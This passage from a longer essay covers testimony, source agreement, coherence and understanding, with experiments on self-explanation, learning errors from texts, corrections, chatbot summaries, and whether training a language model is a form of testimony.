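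Consulting more people also makes the majority less likely to be right when each person is more often wrong than right. If each neighbour is right with probability 0.4, the majority among five is right with probability 0.317, and the majority among twenty-five with probability about 0.15.

This changes when a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose that 30% of sources give the right cause of a fire. If the other 70% are spread evenly over seven wrong causes, each wrong cause gets 10%, so the right answer is the most common. A wrong answer could still be the most common by chance among a few sources, but this is very unlikely among a hundred. If the other 70% all blame an arsonist, the most common answer is wrong, and asking more people only makes it look more certain. Arson would still be the most common answer if only 35% of sources blamed an arsonist and the remaining 35% were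 spread over other wrong causes.

How much agreement between independent sources supports their answer depends on how their errors are distributed. On the same figures, if errors are scattered, two sources both give the right cause with probability 0.3² = 0.09 and the same wrong cause with probability 7 × 0.1² = 0.07. So when two sources agree, they are right 56% of the time, compared with 30% for one source alone. When three agree, they are right 79% of the time. If the wrong sources all blame an arsonist, two sources are both wrong in the same way with probability 0.7² = 0.49. Two sources that agree are then right only 16% of the time, less often than one source alone.

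Experts can also share an error. Many American fire investigators used to believe that a web of fine cracks in window glass showed that someone had started a fire with petrol or a similar liquid. Tests later showed that such cracks form when water cools hot glass quickly, as when firefighters put out a fire. A homeowner who asked several investigators about the same window could have heard the same false answer from each of them, even if they had never discussed the case. Their answers would not have been independent evidence, because they had all learned the same rule.

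A reader who sees only the answers can't always tell which situation she is in. If seven of ten sources blame an arsonist, they may all be repeating a rumour or they may all be right, and she needs to know where they got their information. The contrast also applies to language models, and one experiment trained them on both kinds of error.

### Whether claims that fit together are likely to be true

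Sources often support one another without making the same claim. For example, a neighbour remembers the lights flickering before a fire, an electrician says the circuit was overloaded, and a firefighter reports a melted socket. Many people would take the fit between these claims as a sign that they are true. In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis pointed out that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the story becomes very probable, because they would be very unlikely to agree if it were false. Some later philosophers hoped the same reasoning would show that a coherent set of beliefs is likely to be true.

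Erik Olsson (2005), in *Against Coherence*, stresses that this reasoning works only if the witnesses are independent and each has some credibility. If eight causes are equally likely and two witnesses each pick one at random, a cause they agree on has a one in eight chance of being right, the same as if only one of them had picked it. Agreement can strengthen existing evidence but can't create it. The details of the arson story on the local website fit together perfectly, but one author invented them all, so the fit is no evidence that they are true.

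Even with independent and fairly credible sources, a better fit doesn't always make a set of claims more probable. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) prove this in *Bayesian Epistemology*. They consider sources that are equally reliable and that each report one claim. For three claims, the probability that all three are true, once the sources have reported them, is

a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

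Here a₀ is the probability, before anyone reports anything, that all the claims are true, a₁ is the probability that exactly one is false, and so on. The number x, which measures unreliability, is the probability that a source reports a claim if the claim is false, divided by the probability that it reports the claim if the claim is true. It is 0 for a perfect source and 1 for a source whose reports don't depend on the truth. Each term is multiplied by x once for every false claim, because a source must have got that claim wrong.

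No measure of coherence can guarantee that, of two sets of claims that were equally probable to begin with, the more coherent set ends up more probable. Applying the formula to the two made-up sets in the table shows this.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true, before any reports | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 0% | 60% |
| All three false | 60% | 10% |
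| All true, after reports from weak sources (x = 0.5) | 31% | 28% |
| All true, after reports from good sources (x = 0.05) | 87% | 90% |

Set A does better when the sources are weak, and set B does better when they are good. With good sources, the main risk is that one of them is wrong, and set A is more likely to contain exactly one false claim. With weak sources, two could easily be wrong, and set B is much more likely to contain two false claims. If coherence depends only on how probable the claims are to begin with, neither set can be ranked as more coherent, because either ranking would be wrong for some sources.

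Olsson proves a similar result for witnesses who are either completely reliable or answer at random, when the hearer doesn't know which. Bovens and Hartmann respond by ranking only some pairs of sets by coherence. Olsson concludes that philosophers have overrated coherence, and that incoherence is more useful because it is a sign that something in people's beliefs needs correcting. Someone learning from mixed sources can therefore treat a conflict between two of them as a reason to look further.

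### Testing explanations against cases

Looking further means finding evidence that would be different if another explanation were true. Khalifa describes a person evaluating explanations by considering several, working out what evidence each would have left, and rejecting those whose evidence is missing. If lightning had started the fire, there would have been a storm that night, so the person can reject that explanation if weather records show a clear sky, however many neighbours believe it. She still relies on whoever kept the records, but they had no reason to care about the fire, and their mistakes are unlikely to match the neighbours'.

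Evidence sometimes fits more than one explanation. Khalifa imagines a careful investigator, Fiona, who correctly blames a house fire on the breaker box. A grounding wire, which carries stray current safely away, had shorted at the same moment and would have left exactly the same traces if it had caused the fire. In a later version of the case, her colleague Carmen takes extra readings with a voltmeter and rules out the wire. Khalifa thinks Carmen understands the fire better. Belkoniene replies that Fiona should have considered the wire too, so the example doesn't separate luck from carelessness. He changes it so that Fiona has good reason to believe that every house in the city has new wires that can't short, and doesn't know that this house is the exception. He thinks she then understands the fire as well as Carmen does. They do seem to understand equally well how the fire started, though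 Carmen could also defend her explanation against someone who suspected the wire.

People can also test an explanation on new cases. Belkoniene discusses Boyd's example of Claudius, who correctly learns that a house fire started because a faulty breaker box let the wires overheat. Unknown to him, the city has fitted every other house with a new kind of breaker box, which starts fires by giving off sparks, so his explanation would be wrong for a fire next door. Boyd concludes that Claudius doesn't understand the first fire. Belkoniene answers that he does, and that he only lacks information about which other houses are like it. On either view, Claudius would have to inspect another house to discover the limits of his explanation, because more sources who had studied only the first house couldn't reveal them.

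### Right answers without understanding

Most of these methods tell a person what to believe, and some don't require her to consider how the cause produced the effect. Khalifa compares two people at the fire. Tommy can always tell real fire officers from fake ones but can't tell a good explanation from a bad one. He would believe a real officer who made a mistake, and he wouldn't believe a party guest who got it right. Mira can't tell real officers from fake ones but can recognise the correct explanation whoever gives it. Khalifa thinks Mira clearly understands why the house burned down, but that it is at least an open question whether Tommy does. He accepts that people can gain understanding from reliable testimony, but only as far as it enables them to evaluate explanations for themselves.

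Mira's ability would be hard to acquire, because she needs some facts about the fire before she can evaluate anything, and she may have to get them from people without knowing which of them are reliable. If a party guest lied to her about where the fire began, she could reject the right explanation. So it helps to have some of Tommy's ability too, and Goldman's list is mostly a guide to acquiring it.

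A homeowner who follows that list may settle on the right investigator, and one who asks twenty-five independent neighbours will usually get the right answer to a yes-or-no question. Either can end up with a well-supported belief that the wiring caused the fire. But the neighbours' votes would support that belief just as strongly if the homeowner had no idea what wiring is, and she would then have to ask them again about the barn and its chewed cables.

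## Experiments on learning from written explanations

A homeowner who knows only that the wiring caused the fire has to ask again whether the barn is at risk. Psychologists who study reading look for a similar limitation, using different tests for whether readers remember what a text said and whether they have worked out how the thing it describes behaves. They can also get readers to think more about a text and measure the effect, which gives some evidence about the pessimist's claim that hearers must do the work of understanding themselves.

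### Remembering a text and modelling what it describes

The psychologist Walter Kintsch and his colleagues distinguished three levels at which a reader can represent a text, which Graesser and Zwaan define as follows. The surface code is the exact wording, which people usually keep only for the latest clause. The textbase is the meaning of what the text states, plus the few inferences needed to make it coherent, such as working out who "she" is. The situation model represents what the text is about. Wolfe and Bowdle (2024), in *Textbase and situation model representations as educational constructs*, add that readers build the situation model partly from what they already know, so two people can form different models of the same page.

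Suppose a newspaper reports that rats chewed the cables in a barn and that the straw caught fire in the night. Anyone who knows English can form a textbase containing those two statements, just as the boy whose father blamed the wiring has a textbase containing one. A reader who knows that damaged cables get hot will also picture a hot cable lying in the straw, and can work out that the barn would have survived if the power had been off.

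Wolfe and Bowdle think that multiple-choice, true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions are usually suited to testing the textbase, and essays and short answers to testing the situation model. They allow for exceptions, and there must be many, since a student can memorise an essay and a multiple-choice question can describe a new case. The content of a question matters more than its format. For *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) wrote questions about the human circulatory system by checking which facts their text stated and which a reader would have to infer. The table compares their four kinds of question with the six abilities on Hills's list.

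| Kind of question | Example | What a right answer is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the text | What does haemoglobin transport? | Memory for a fact, and none of the six abilities |
| Joins two stated facts | Besides the valves, what keeps blood moving up from the legs? | Following an explanation |
| Needs an inference | Why is there no valve in the vein that runs from the lungs to the heart? | Giving the right reason when the text hasn't stated it |
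| Applies the system to health | How can a snake bite on the ankle kill quickly if the venom paralyses muscles? | Giving the right reason in a new case |

To answer the third question, a reader has to realise that the lungs are close to the heart, so the heart can push blood through them hard enough that it won't flow backwards. To answer the fourth, the reader has to realise that the same blood goes round the whole body and carries the venom with it. Both questions give an outcome, and the reader has to find the cause. A question about what happens to someone with a leaky heart valve would instead test whether the reader can predict an outcome from its cause. Someone who can do one can usually do the other, but a test made up only of "why" questions wouldn't identify readers who can explain outcomes but not predict them.

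### Pupils who explained a textbook to themselves

In 1989, Chi and colleagues asked eight college students to talk through worked examples in a physics textbook. The four who did best on later problems averaged 82% and had given about 15 explanations of their own per example, while the other four averaged 46% and had given about three. The explaining might have helped, or better students might explain more. To find out, Chi and colleagues needed to compare people who were made to explain with people who were not.

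Twenty-four eighth-graders from a city school, none of whom had taken biology, took part in the 1994 experiment. They read 101 sentences about the circulatory system from a popular high-school textbook, each on its own sheet of paper. Fourteen pupils had to explain what each sentence meant before going on to the next. At 22 points the experimenter also asked them what a part of the system was for. The other ten read the passage twice without any prompts. All the pupils answered questions before and after reading, and they could look back at the text during the final test.

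Scores rose by 32 percentage points among pupils who explained and by 22 among those who read twice. On the two harder kinds of question, those who explained gained 22.6 points and those who read twice gained 12.5. The researchers also inferred from each pupil's remarks and drawings how they thought blood travelled. Half of the 24 began by thinking it made a single loop from the heart to the body and back. It actually makes two loops, one through the lungs and one through the rest of the body, and passes through the heart between them. Eight of the 14 pupils prompted to explain ended up with the most accurate model, compared with two of nine in the other group (the tenth had it before he started).

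The four prompted pupils who explained most gave 87 explanations on average, and all four reached the correct model. Of four who explained much less, averaging 29, only one did. The pupils who explained less also went back to the text for 11 of the 54 final questions, compared with two for the others. These comparisons have the same weakness as the physics study, because nobody assigned the pupils to explain more or less. But scores on a standard achievement test didn't account for the difference between prompted and unprompted pupils, and within the prompted group, the weaker pupils gained as much as the stronger ones.

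The groups also differed in ways other than explaining. The control group read the passage twice to even out the time, but the pupils who explained it still spent an average of two hours and five minutes on it, compared with one hour and six minutes for the control group. The 22 questions about what each part was for may have directed the explaining group's attention to what the test would cover. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only 24 pupils.

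The pupils' comments while reading are at least as informative as their scores. The textbook says that a wall called the septum divides the heart, and that one side pumps blood to the lungs and the other to the rest of the body, but it doesn't say what the septum is for. One girl worked out that it stops the blood from getting mixed up. Nobody had told her this, though the textbook's author presumably knew it. The prompted pupils correctly explained the purpose of 73% of the parts whose purpose the text left out, which isn't much lower than the 85% for parts whose purpose it gave. Chi and colleagues point out that a text that spelled out every such relation would be ridiculously long, so readers always have to supply some of them.

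About a quarter of the pupils' explanations were wrong, but this doesn't seem to have harmed their learning. Chi and colleagues suggest that this was because the book, which was always right, eventually contradicted the mistakes. One boy thought that blood went straight from the lungs to the rest of the body. When he read that it returned to the heart first, he saw that the heart must pump it a second time. A reader of a less reliable book could not count on such corrections.

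Chi and colleagues contrast him with a pupil in someone else's research who had read about blood clots. When asked how a cut heals, the pupil said that platelets form a scab, which protects the skin. When asked for his own theory, he said that the cut blood vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it until it heals. Like Lilith, who taught a theory of climate change that she rejected, he could give an explanation without believing it, but he probably hadn't rejected it. He seems never to have noticed that the two explanations conflict, and he would have passed any test of the text's content alone.

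### Whether readers do better without being told

Many other researchers have since asked learners to explain things to themselves. In 2018, Bisra and colleagues combined 69 comparisons from 64 reports in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of separate studies. Learners who were prompted to do this scored higher overall than those who were not, with an effect size of 0.55, meaning that the difference between the average scores was 0.55 times the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prompted learner did better than about 71% of the unprompted ones.

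*Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a short review for teachers by Clearing House Unterricht, reports an effect of self-explanation of 0.79 in the 14 studies in which people learned from a text, as Chi's pupils did, and 0.48 in the 20 in which they solved problems. But Bisra and colleagues found no statistically reliable difference between kinds of task. Asking people to explain their own planning or performance hardly helped, with an effect of 0.19 in three studies, perhaps because they were thinking about themselves instead of the subject.

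The extra time doesn't fully explain the benefit. The effect size was 0.72 in studies where the learners who explained took longer, and 0.41 where both groups took about the same time. Bisra and colleagues couldn't rule out that this difference was due to chance, and most researchers hadn't reported how long each group took. But in one study of primary-school mathematics, pupils who spent the same amount of time practising more problems did about as well as those who explained.

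The comparison most relevant to pessimism is between learners who produced explanations and learners who were given them. Those who produced explanations did better, with an effect size of 0.35. Their advantage over learners who got no extra explanation was 0.67, so being given an explanation seems to provide a good part of the benefit. Bisra and colleagues think that people who construct an explanation connect it to what they already know, and that the result suits them better than one written for everybody. In one experiment, learners who could ask for an explanation after trying to produce their own did worse than learners who couldn't, probably because they tried less hard.

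This supports the pessimist's view that understanding depends on what the hearer does. It doesn't show that nobody can understand without effort, because no experimenter can stop people from thinking while they read. Chi and colleagues admit that some of their unprompted pupils may have been explaining silently. Two of these pupils drew 21 and 17 diagrams, and in the prompted group only pupils who explained a lot drew that many. The experiments also don't test whether people can effortlessly understand a simple explanation, such as "I'm late because of the traffic", because the researchers chose material hard enough for scores to vary.

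The experiments also can't settle whether the pupils' understanding was transmitted. A pessimist can say that the textbook only supplied information and the pupils reached the understanding themselves. Grimm, who thinks hearers always do some of the work, can reply that the pupils would have understood nothing about the septum without the textbook, and that prompting made them better prepared to learn from it. Both can accept all the test results, which measure how well a method of learning works, not how much credit the reader and the author each deserve.

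### Readers who learn more from a worse text

If readers benefit from working out connections, a text that states fewer of them might teach more. Danielle McNamara and colleagues, including Kintsch, tested this in *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (1996). They gave pupils one of four versions of a science text, which varied in how clearly they linked each sentence to the next and each part to the overall topic. Pupils who knew little about the subject learned more from the version with the clearest links, while those who already knew a good deal learned more from the version with the fewest.

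The knowledgeable pupils' advantage appeared in questions that called for inferences or problem solving and in a task that involved sorting key words into groups, all of which measure the situation model. It didn't appear in the same way when pupils recalled the text or answered questions about what it said. McNamara and colleagues conclude that the gaps forced readers who could fill them to think harder. Someone who knows how the heart works can see why a sentence about valves follows one about pressure, while a beginner only finds the jump confusing.

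Editing Research's *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing* (2022) quotes the researchers' remark that overly explicit writing "prevents the audience from actively processing what we have to say". It suggests that writers leave out some words such as "therefore" so that students make the connection themselves, and adjust this to what their readers know. The adjustment is essential because the same omissions would hurt beginners. The effect is also less dependable than the quotation implies. Even in McNamara's own work, clearer links sometimes made no difference to tests of the situation model. She and Tenaha O'Reilly later found that a poorly connected text benefited only knowledgeable readers who were less skilled at reading. They suggest that skilled readers make the connections anyway.

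Stating more of the connections therefore helps beginners, as an optimist would expect, but it can replace thinking for readers who could supply the connections themselves. A father who wants his son to understand the fire should explain how a damaged wire heats up, but he might do better to let an apprentice electrician work it out.

### Why people think they understand more than they do

Readers are poor judges of when they need more explanation. Wolfe and Bowdle report that students tend to misjudge how well they have understood a text. Their judgments improve after a delay, apparently because the textbase fades faster than the situation model. Straight after reading, students can still remember the sentences and may take this as a sign that they understand them. Rereading, which university students in one survey named as their most common way of studying, mainly strengthens the textbase.

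Doing well during practice can similarly mislead people into choosing a worse way to study. In mathematics, students do well during practice when they work on one type of problem at a time. Students who mix the types learn more slowly but later do better on new problems, because they have had to learn which formula fits which problem.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied overconfidence about explanations in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002) by asking students to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The ratings fell after the students wrote out step by step how some of the devices worked. They rose after the students read an expert's explanation, so the students had not simply lost confidence in general. Ratings fell much less when students had to name capital cities, describe a procedure or retell the plot of a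 film.

Rozenblit and Keil call this the illusion of explanatory depth. They suggest that people mistake what they could work out by examining a device for what they already know. Most people also seldom have to give a full explanation, so they discover gaps there less often than they discover that they have forgotten a capital. The finding is a problem for anyone who thinks that feeling one understands is a reliable sign of understanding. It also suggests a simple test, which is to try to write the explanation down. This tests Hills's second ability, explaining in one's own words.

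Later researchers have repeated the basic result, including with political policies. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that after people tried to explain how policies would work, they rated their understanding of them lower and became more moderate in their views. In three preregistered attempts to repeat this, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) found that explaining still lowered people's ratings of their understanding but did not make their views more moderate. The illusion therefore seems solid, though exposing it may not change people's other views.

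Other people's understanding can also inflate a person's sense of her own. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb invented natural phenomena and told some participants that scientists understood them and others that scientists did not yet. No participant received an explanation, but those who were told that scientists understood the phenomenon rated their own understanding higher. The effect disappeared when participants were told that the scientists' explanation was secret, so it seems to depend on whether participants could have had access to the explanation. Sloman and Rabb think that people don't sharply separate what they know from what their community knows.

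Rabb, Sloman and John Han found the same effect in five later experiments on public policies, with more than 1,700 participants. This is good evidence that the effect is not limited to imaginary phenomena, though two of the three also worked on the original research. The woman who learned from her doctor that smoking causes cancer could make the same mistake. She knows that scientists have the explanation and that she could ask for it, so she may feel that she already has some of it. But she has no more of the abilities that Hills lists than she would if the scientists had kept the explanation secret.

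People seem to be stricter when judging others. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo found little difference between knowledge and understanding when they asked people about luck, but they did find one in *Depth and Deference* (2016). Participants were more reluctant to say that someone with very little explanatory information understood something than that she knew it. This supports Hills's claim that most people distinguish knowing why from understanding why, which Hazlett wanted to see tested. The participants' reluctance was also related to how willing they were to defer to the person. The researchers suggest that saying who understands something helps others decide whom to consult. That would explain why someone who can only repeat an expert's conclusion is credited with knowledge more readily than with understanding, as there is little point in consulting her when the expert is available.

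These results don't contradict Sloman and Rabb's. A participant who reads about another person can see how little that person can explain, but she rates herself before anyone has asked her to explain anything.

### Learning from a chatbot's summary

A chatbot's summary spares the reader the work of finding and comparing sources. If self-explanation helps because readers make connections for themselves, people should learn less from such summaries. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested this in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search on Depth of Learning* (2025), which reports seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. People learned about a topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either a language model's summary or ordinary search results, and then wrote advice for someone else.

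The people who had read summaries reported learning less deeply and felt less invested in their advice. Their advice was shorter and less original, and recipients were less likely to adopt it. This happened even when the summary and the web pages contained the same core facts, and when the summary linked to its sources. The participants' own reports are weak evidence, because people judge their own understanding badly. The advice is better evidence, since writing it resembles explaining something in one's own words, but it also reflects effort, and someone who understood gardening well could still write short, dull advice.

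In *Effects of LLM Use and Note-taking on Reading Comprehension and Memory* (2025), Pia Kreijkes and colleagues had 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 study two passages by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. When tested three days later, the pupils understood and remembered more of what they had studied with notes, with or without the chatbot, than of what they had studied with the chatbot alone. Most of them nevertheless preferred the chatbot and thought it helped them more.

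All the pupils had the original passage in front of them, so the experiment shows the benefit of taking notes more clearly than any harm from summaries. Melumad and Yun compare summaries with sources, but their measure shows less about what people understood. Neither experiment shows whether the learners could deal with a new case, as the snake-bite question did for Chi's pupils.

A chatbot can also prompt readers to explain a text to themselves. Bisra and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a computer could do this by generating questions about the text, even if it could not tell whether the answers were right. A chatbot that asked a learner why the septum matters and waited for an answer would be closer to Chi's experimenter than one that summarised the chapter. The learner would still need a reliable text so that she could correct her mistakes.

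## Experiments on reading texts that contain errors

Chi's pupils could correct their own mistakes because their textbook was always right. Other psychologists have put errors into texts to find out whether readers notice them and what they believe afterwards.

### False facts in stories

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, had people read short stories that contained claims about the real world, some of them false. After a short delay, the readers took a general knowledge test. They did better on questions that a story had answered correctly, but they also gave false answers from the stories, and repeated reading made these false answers more common. The readers were aware that they were using the stories, yet they also became more likely to say that they had known the answers before the experiment, even false answers that people rarely give without having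 read the story.

In a later experiment of the same kind, 72 undergraduates read two stories that mentioned 24 facts. In one sentence, for example, a character wanted to cross "the Pacific, the world's largest ocean", while other versions of the sentence named the Atlantic or no ocean. On the test, the students were told to leave a question blank if they didn't know the answer.

| What the story gave | Students who gave the correct answer | Students who gave the false answer |
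|---|---|---|
| The correct fact | 51.4% | 3.5% |
| No answer | 30.6% | 4.6% |
| A false fact | 21.2% | 36.5% |

Reading a false fact made students about eight times as likely to give the false answer and reduced their correct answers by nearly a third.

Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, tested people's general knowledge two weeks before they read the stories. The stories misled them just as much about facts they had known as about facts they hadn't, and even about facts they had been most confident of. These readers probably hadn't forgotten what they knew. People answering a quick question may give whatever answer comes to mind most easily, and these readers had seen the story's answer more recently. *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors* found that people who had just studied the correct answers resisted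 the errors, but people who had only recalled the answers for themselves did not. This partly fits the explanation.

In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio warned students that the stories contained errors, but these students relied on the errors as much as students who weren't warned. Giving students stories in simpler language, which should have left them more attention for spotting errors, made no difference. In another experiment, presenting the stories more slowly made readers repeat more errors. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh found in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors* (2011) that drawing attention to specific errors also made readers repeat more of them. Having students press a key each time they found an error reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Readers can evidently check what they read but seldom do so unless something keeps reminding them.

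Forgetting where a fact came from doesn't fully explain why readers repeat errors from texts. In *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, Fazio and Marsh (2008) found that schoolchildren of all ages learned correct facts from stories, but only the older children repeated the false ones. The older children were also better at remembering which facts came from the stories.

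### False claims that come with reasons

Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, tested general claims, such as that seat belts save lives, rather than isolated facts such as which ocean is the largest. They gave 28 students a 19-page story in which the characters discussed 16 such claims, half of them in a false version. The characters also gave reasons, and one who opposed seat belts said that a belt could trap someone who needed to get out of a car quickly. The students then judged whether statements were true in everyday life. They were wrong 29% of the time after reading a false version and 15% of the time after a true one. Students who had read an unrelated story were wrong 14% of the time, so the true versions did not reduce errors and the false ones roughly doubled them.

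Another 28 students had to correct the story in pencil while they read it. They were wrong 18% of the time after false versions and 14% after true ones. On average they marked only about half of the false claims. They later misjudged 11% of the claims they had marked and 26% of those they had missed. Some of this gap must reflect prior knowledge, because a student who is sure that seat belts save lives is more likely both to correct the story and to answer the question correctly. The groups were also small, so it is uncertain how much the editing helped.

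Readers make some use of what they know about a narrator. In the experiment with 72 students, each student read one story with a careless, forgetful narrator and one with a conscientious narrator. They repeated 32% of the careless narrator's false facts and 41% of the conscientious narrator's. In *Facts from Fiction*, a master's thesis, Houts (2021) had some narrators begin with two absurd errors, such as that the Pilgrims' first boat was the Titanic. Readers then learned less from a true fact later in the story, but the absurd errors did not reliably make them less likely to repeat a plausible false one. If that result holds up, readers of an obviously bad source may learn less of what it gets right and still pick up its subtler mistakes.

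### Corrections that don't fully work

The readers of these stories never learned which facts were false. In other experiments, researchers tell readers about the error, and many readers still rely on the false information. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994) showed it with a story about a warehouse fire. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) repeated the experiment online in French.

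Their 44 participants read 15 short messages about the fire, one at a time, without being able to go back. The messages suggested that a short circuit in a closet's wiring might have started the fire. For 21 participants, the sixth message reported that the closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. The thirteenth message, from a police investigator, told them the closet had in fact been empty. The other 23 read from the start that the closet was empty, and their thirteenth message was about firefighters leaving hospital.

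The participants then answered six questions, such as where the explosions had probably happened. For each question they divided ten points among four answers according to how plausible they found them. One answer to each question fitted the paint and gas. On average, participants who had read the false report gave those answers 21.7 of a possible 60 points. The others gave them 15.8, close to the 15 that an even split would give. The two groups remembered the messages equally well.

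The effect size was 0.69, less than half of the 1.52 in the original experiment. With so few participants, the true effect could be anywhere from very small to large. Connor Desai and Reimers (2019), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, found no difference between the groups in a similar experiment. However, their control group also read about paint and gas, in a message saying that the closet had not contained any. They concluded that merely mentioning paint and gas had influenced both groups. Laurent and colleagues object that readers might think of flammable materials anyway, or that the correction might have worked.

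The size of the effect also depends on the story. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, 65% of those who read a plain correction of the warehouse story still referred to the false report while acknowledging that it had been corrected. For a story about a van crash, 22% did.

### Why a replacement works better than a denial

Johnson and Seifert found that readers relied on a false report just as much when it was corrected immediately as when it was corrected later. This counts against the idea that readers draw conclusions from the report and then fail to undo them all, since those who were corrected immediately had little time to draw any. Readers relied on the report less when they were given an alternative explanation that could take over its causal role. For the warehouse, Laurent and colleagues suggest adding that a criminal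 started the fire. A reader who is told only that the closet was empty has to give up her explanation of the explosions without getting another.

Her reluctance may be partly reasonable. She has two conflicting reports about the closet, and the explosions fit the one about gas cylinders. If she gives that report a modest chance of being true, she may remember the correction but doubt it. An alternative cause gives her a reason to accept the correction, because it also explains the explosions.

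Memory probably also matters, since a correction helps only if readers recall it when they recall the error. In line with this, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) found that a detailed warning about the continued influence effect reduced it but did not eliminate it, and that a general reminder that people don't always check facts was less effective.

Teachers face the same problem with students who arrive with wrong ideas. A refutation text states a common mistake, says that it is wrong and explains the correct view. *Debunking myths in medical education*, a review, argues that students need not only the correct information but also the reasoning behind it and a chance to compare it with their own ideas. *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology* tested refutation texts on medical students, whose understanding improved, but no more than that of students who read standard texts. The researchers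 suggest that both groups improved because both kinds of text contained the answer and an explanation. This agrees with the warehouse experiments, though the researchers didn't test a denial without an explanation. Earlier studies in higher education had found an added benefit from refutation. The medical students' misconceptions were harder to correct than gaps in their knowledge.

Plain corrections still help somewhat. In *Debriefing works*, researchers told about 1,500 people that the news stories they had read in a study were fabricated. At a follow-up, these people rated fake stories as less true than they had before, and rated the fake stories they had already seen as less true than new ones. However, it is easier to rate a story as false than to stop reasoning from it.

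### How historians read conflicting documents

Historians work with sources that disagree, often with nobody to tell them which is wrong. Wineburg (1991), in *Historical Problem Solving*, asked eight historians and eight high-school seniors to think aloud while they examined documents and pictures about the Battle of Lexington, which opened the American Revolutionary War. The historians tended to check who had written a document before reading it, and to compare it with the others. The students mostly read each document for what it said. Wineburg reports that the historians kept doubting and qualifying their interpretations, while the students quickly settled on one and typically did not reconsider it.

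Knowing more about the battle might explain why the historians did better, but Wineburg notes that only four of them considered themselves specialists in American history. According to Marino, Wineburg's work shows that historians can ask good questions about evidence they have never seen before, an ability separate from knowing the facts. The comparison involved only 16 people, who also differed in age and education, so it can't show how the historians acquired this ability. In *Historical Thinking*, Cowgill and Waring (2017) repeated part of the study with teachers and students, and mainly reported abilities that the participants lacked. Teaching history evidently doesn't guarantee that a person can read sources as a historian does.

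A historian can also learn from a false document. An officer's exaggerated report of enemy numbers is poor evidence of how many soldiers there were, but good evidence of what he wanted his superiors to believe. The students who read only for content would have either accepted the number or dismissed the report.

### Children who remember who was right

Young children use a simpler method. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes a well-known experiment by Melissa Koenig, Paul Harris and colleagues in which two people name familiar objects. One is always right, and the other is always wrong and might call a cup a ball. When the two then give different names for an object the child has never seen, preschool children tend to accept the name from the person who was right before. They are using Goldman's fifth kind of evidence, a track record, which they can check because they already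 know what the familiar objects are called.

Children weigh a speaker's past accuracy against other cues, such as confidence. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers who knew nothing else about two speakers sided with the more confident one 59% of the time. When the confident speaker had earlier been wrong about familiar animals, this fell to about 40%. Both figures differ reliably from the 50% expected by chance, but only by about 10 points, so many children must have chosen for other reasons. According to *Development of strategic social information seeking*, when speakers are equally accurate, children prefer those with a native accent or of their own gender.

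*Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience* (2025) points out that young children may be judging the person rather than the quality of the information. It is less clear whether they notice when several people are repeating the same source, as a guru's followers do. The children resemble Khalifa's Tommy, who can tell real fire officers from fake ones but can't evaluate an explanation.

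### From false facts to misunderstanding

Most of these results concern single facts, which give readers few ways to catch a mistake. Nothing else in a story about a sailor conflicts with the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, so readers can catch the error only by remembering the right answer. In a connected subject, other statements can expose a mistake, as they did for Chi's pupils. The rates from the story experiments may therefore overstate how often a mostly accurate biology book would mislead its readers. They would also be a poor guide to a book whose errors supported one another. The seat-belt story is a small example of this, since the character's reason made the false claim more plausible.

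An error can also spread through the reader's own reasoning. *Inferring facts from fiction* tested facts that no story stated but that readers could deduce by combining two sentences. For example, a reader could conclude that the Atlantic is the deepest ocean if a story called it the largest and later mentioned that the largest ocean is also the deepest. False references affected what people later remembered about these deducible facts, as correct ones did. Hills counts the ability to draw conclusions from what one has learned as part of understanding, and here its use produced additional false beliefs.

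The warehouse experiments come closer to testing understanding because readers have to explain why something happened. But readers who wrongly blame the gas cylinders already know how gas cylinders explode, and would probably be right about a different warehouse that really did contain gas. The error damages their understanding of that one fire but not of how such fires start. Learning a false account of how gas burns would be much worse, since the mistake would carry over to every new case.

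To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to give beginners a mixture of correct and incorrect explanations of a subject such as blood circulation, then ask about cases that none of the texts mentioned. Chi's question about the snake bite would be a good one, since a reader who had learned that the blood in the legs never leaves them would get it wrong.

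## Whether training a model on text is a form of testimony

Researchers studying how beginners cope with a mixture of right and wrong explanations would have to keep those beginners away from every other source. That is hard with pupils but easy with language models, because researchers can choose all the text a model learns from. How much these experiments show about testimony depends on whether a model in training resembles a hearer.

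### Five features of testimony

In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Brett Reynolds writes that testimony ordinarily involves assertion, responsibility, trust, uptake and defeaters. Uptake is the hearer taking in what the speaker says, and defeaters are reasons for doubt that would make her give it up. Suppose a model's corpus contains an investigator's report that faulty wiring caused a fire.

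A fire investigator's report is an assertion made to the homeowner or an insurer. A model trained on it is at most an eavesdropper, but people learn plenty from conversations and letters meant for others. A more important difference from ordinary testimony is that training treats her report and an arson story from a novel the same way, as text to predict.

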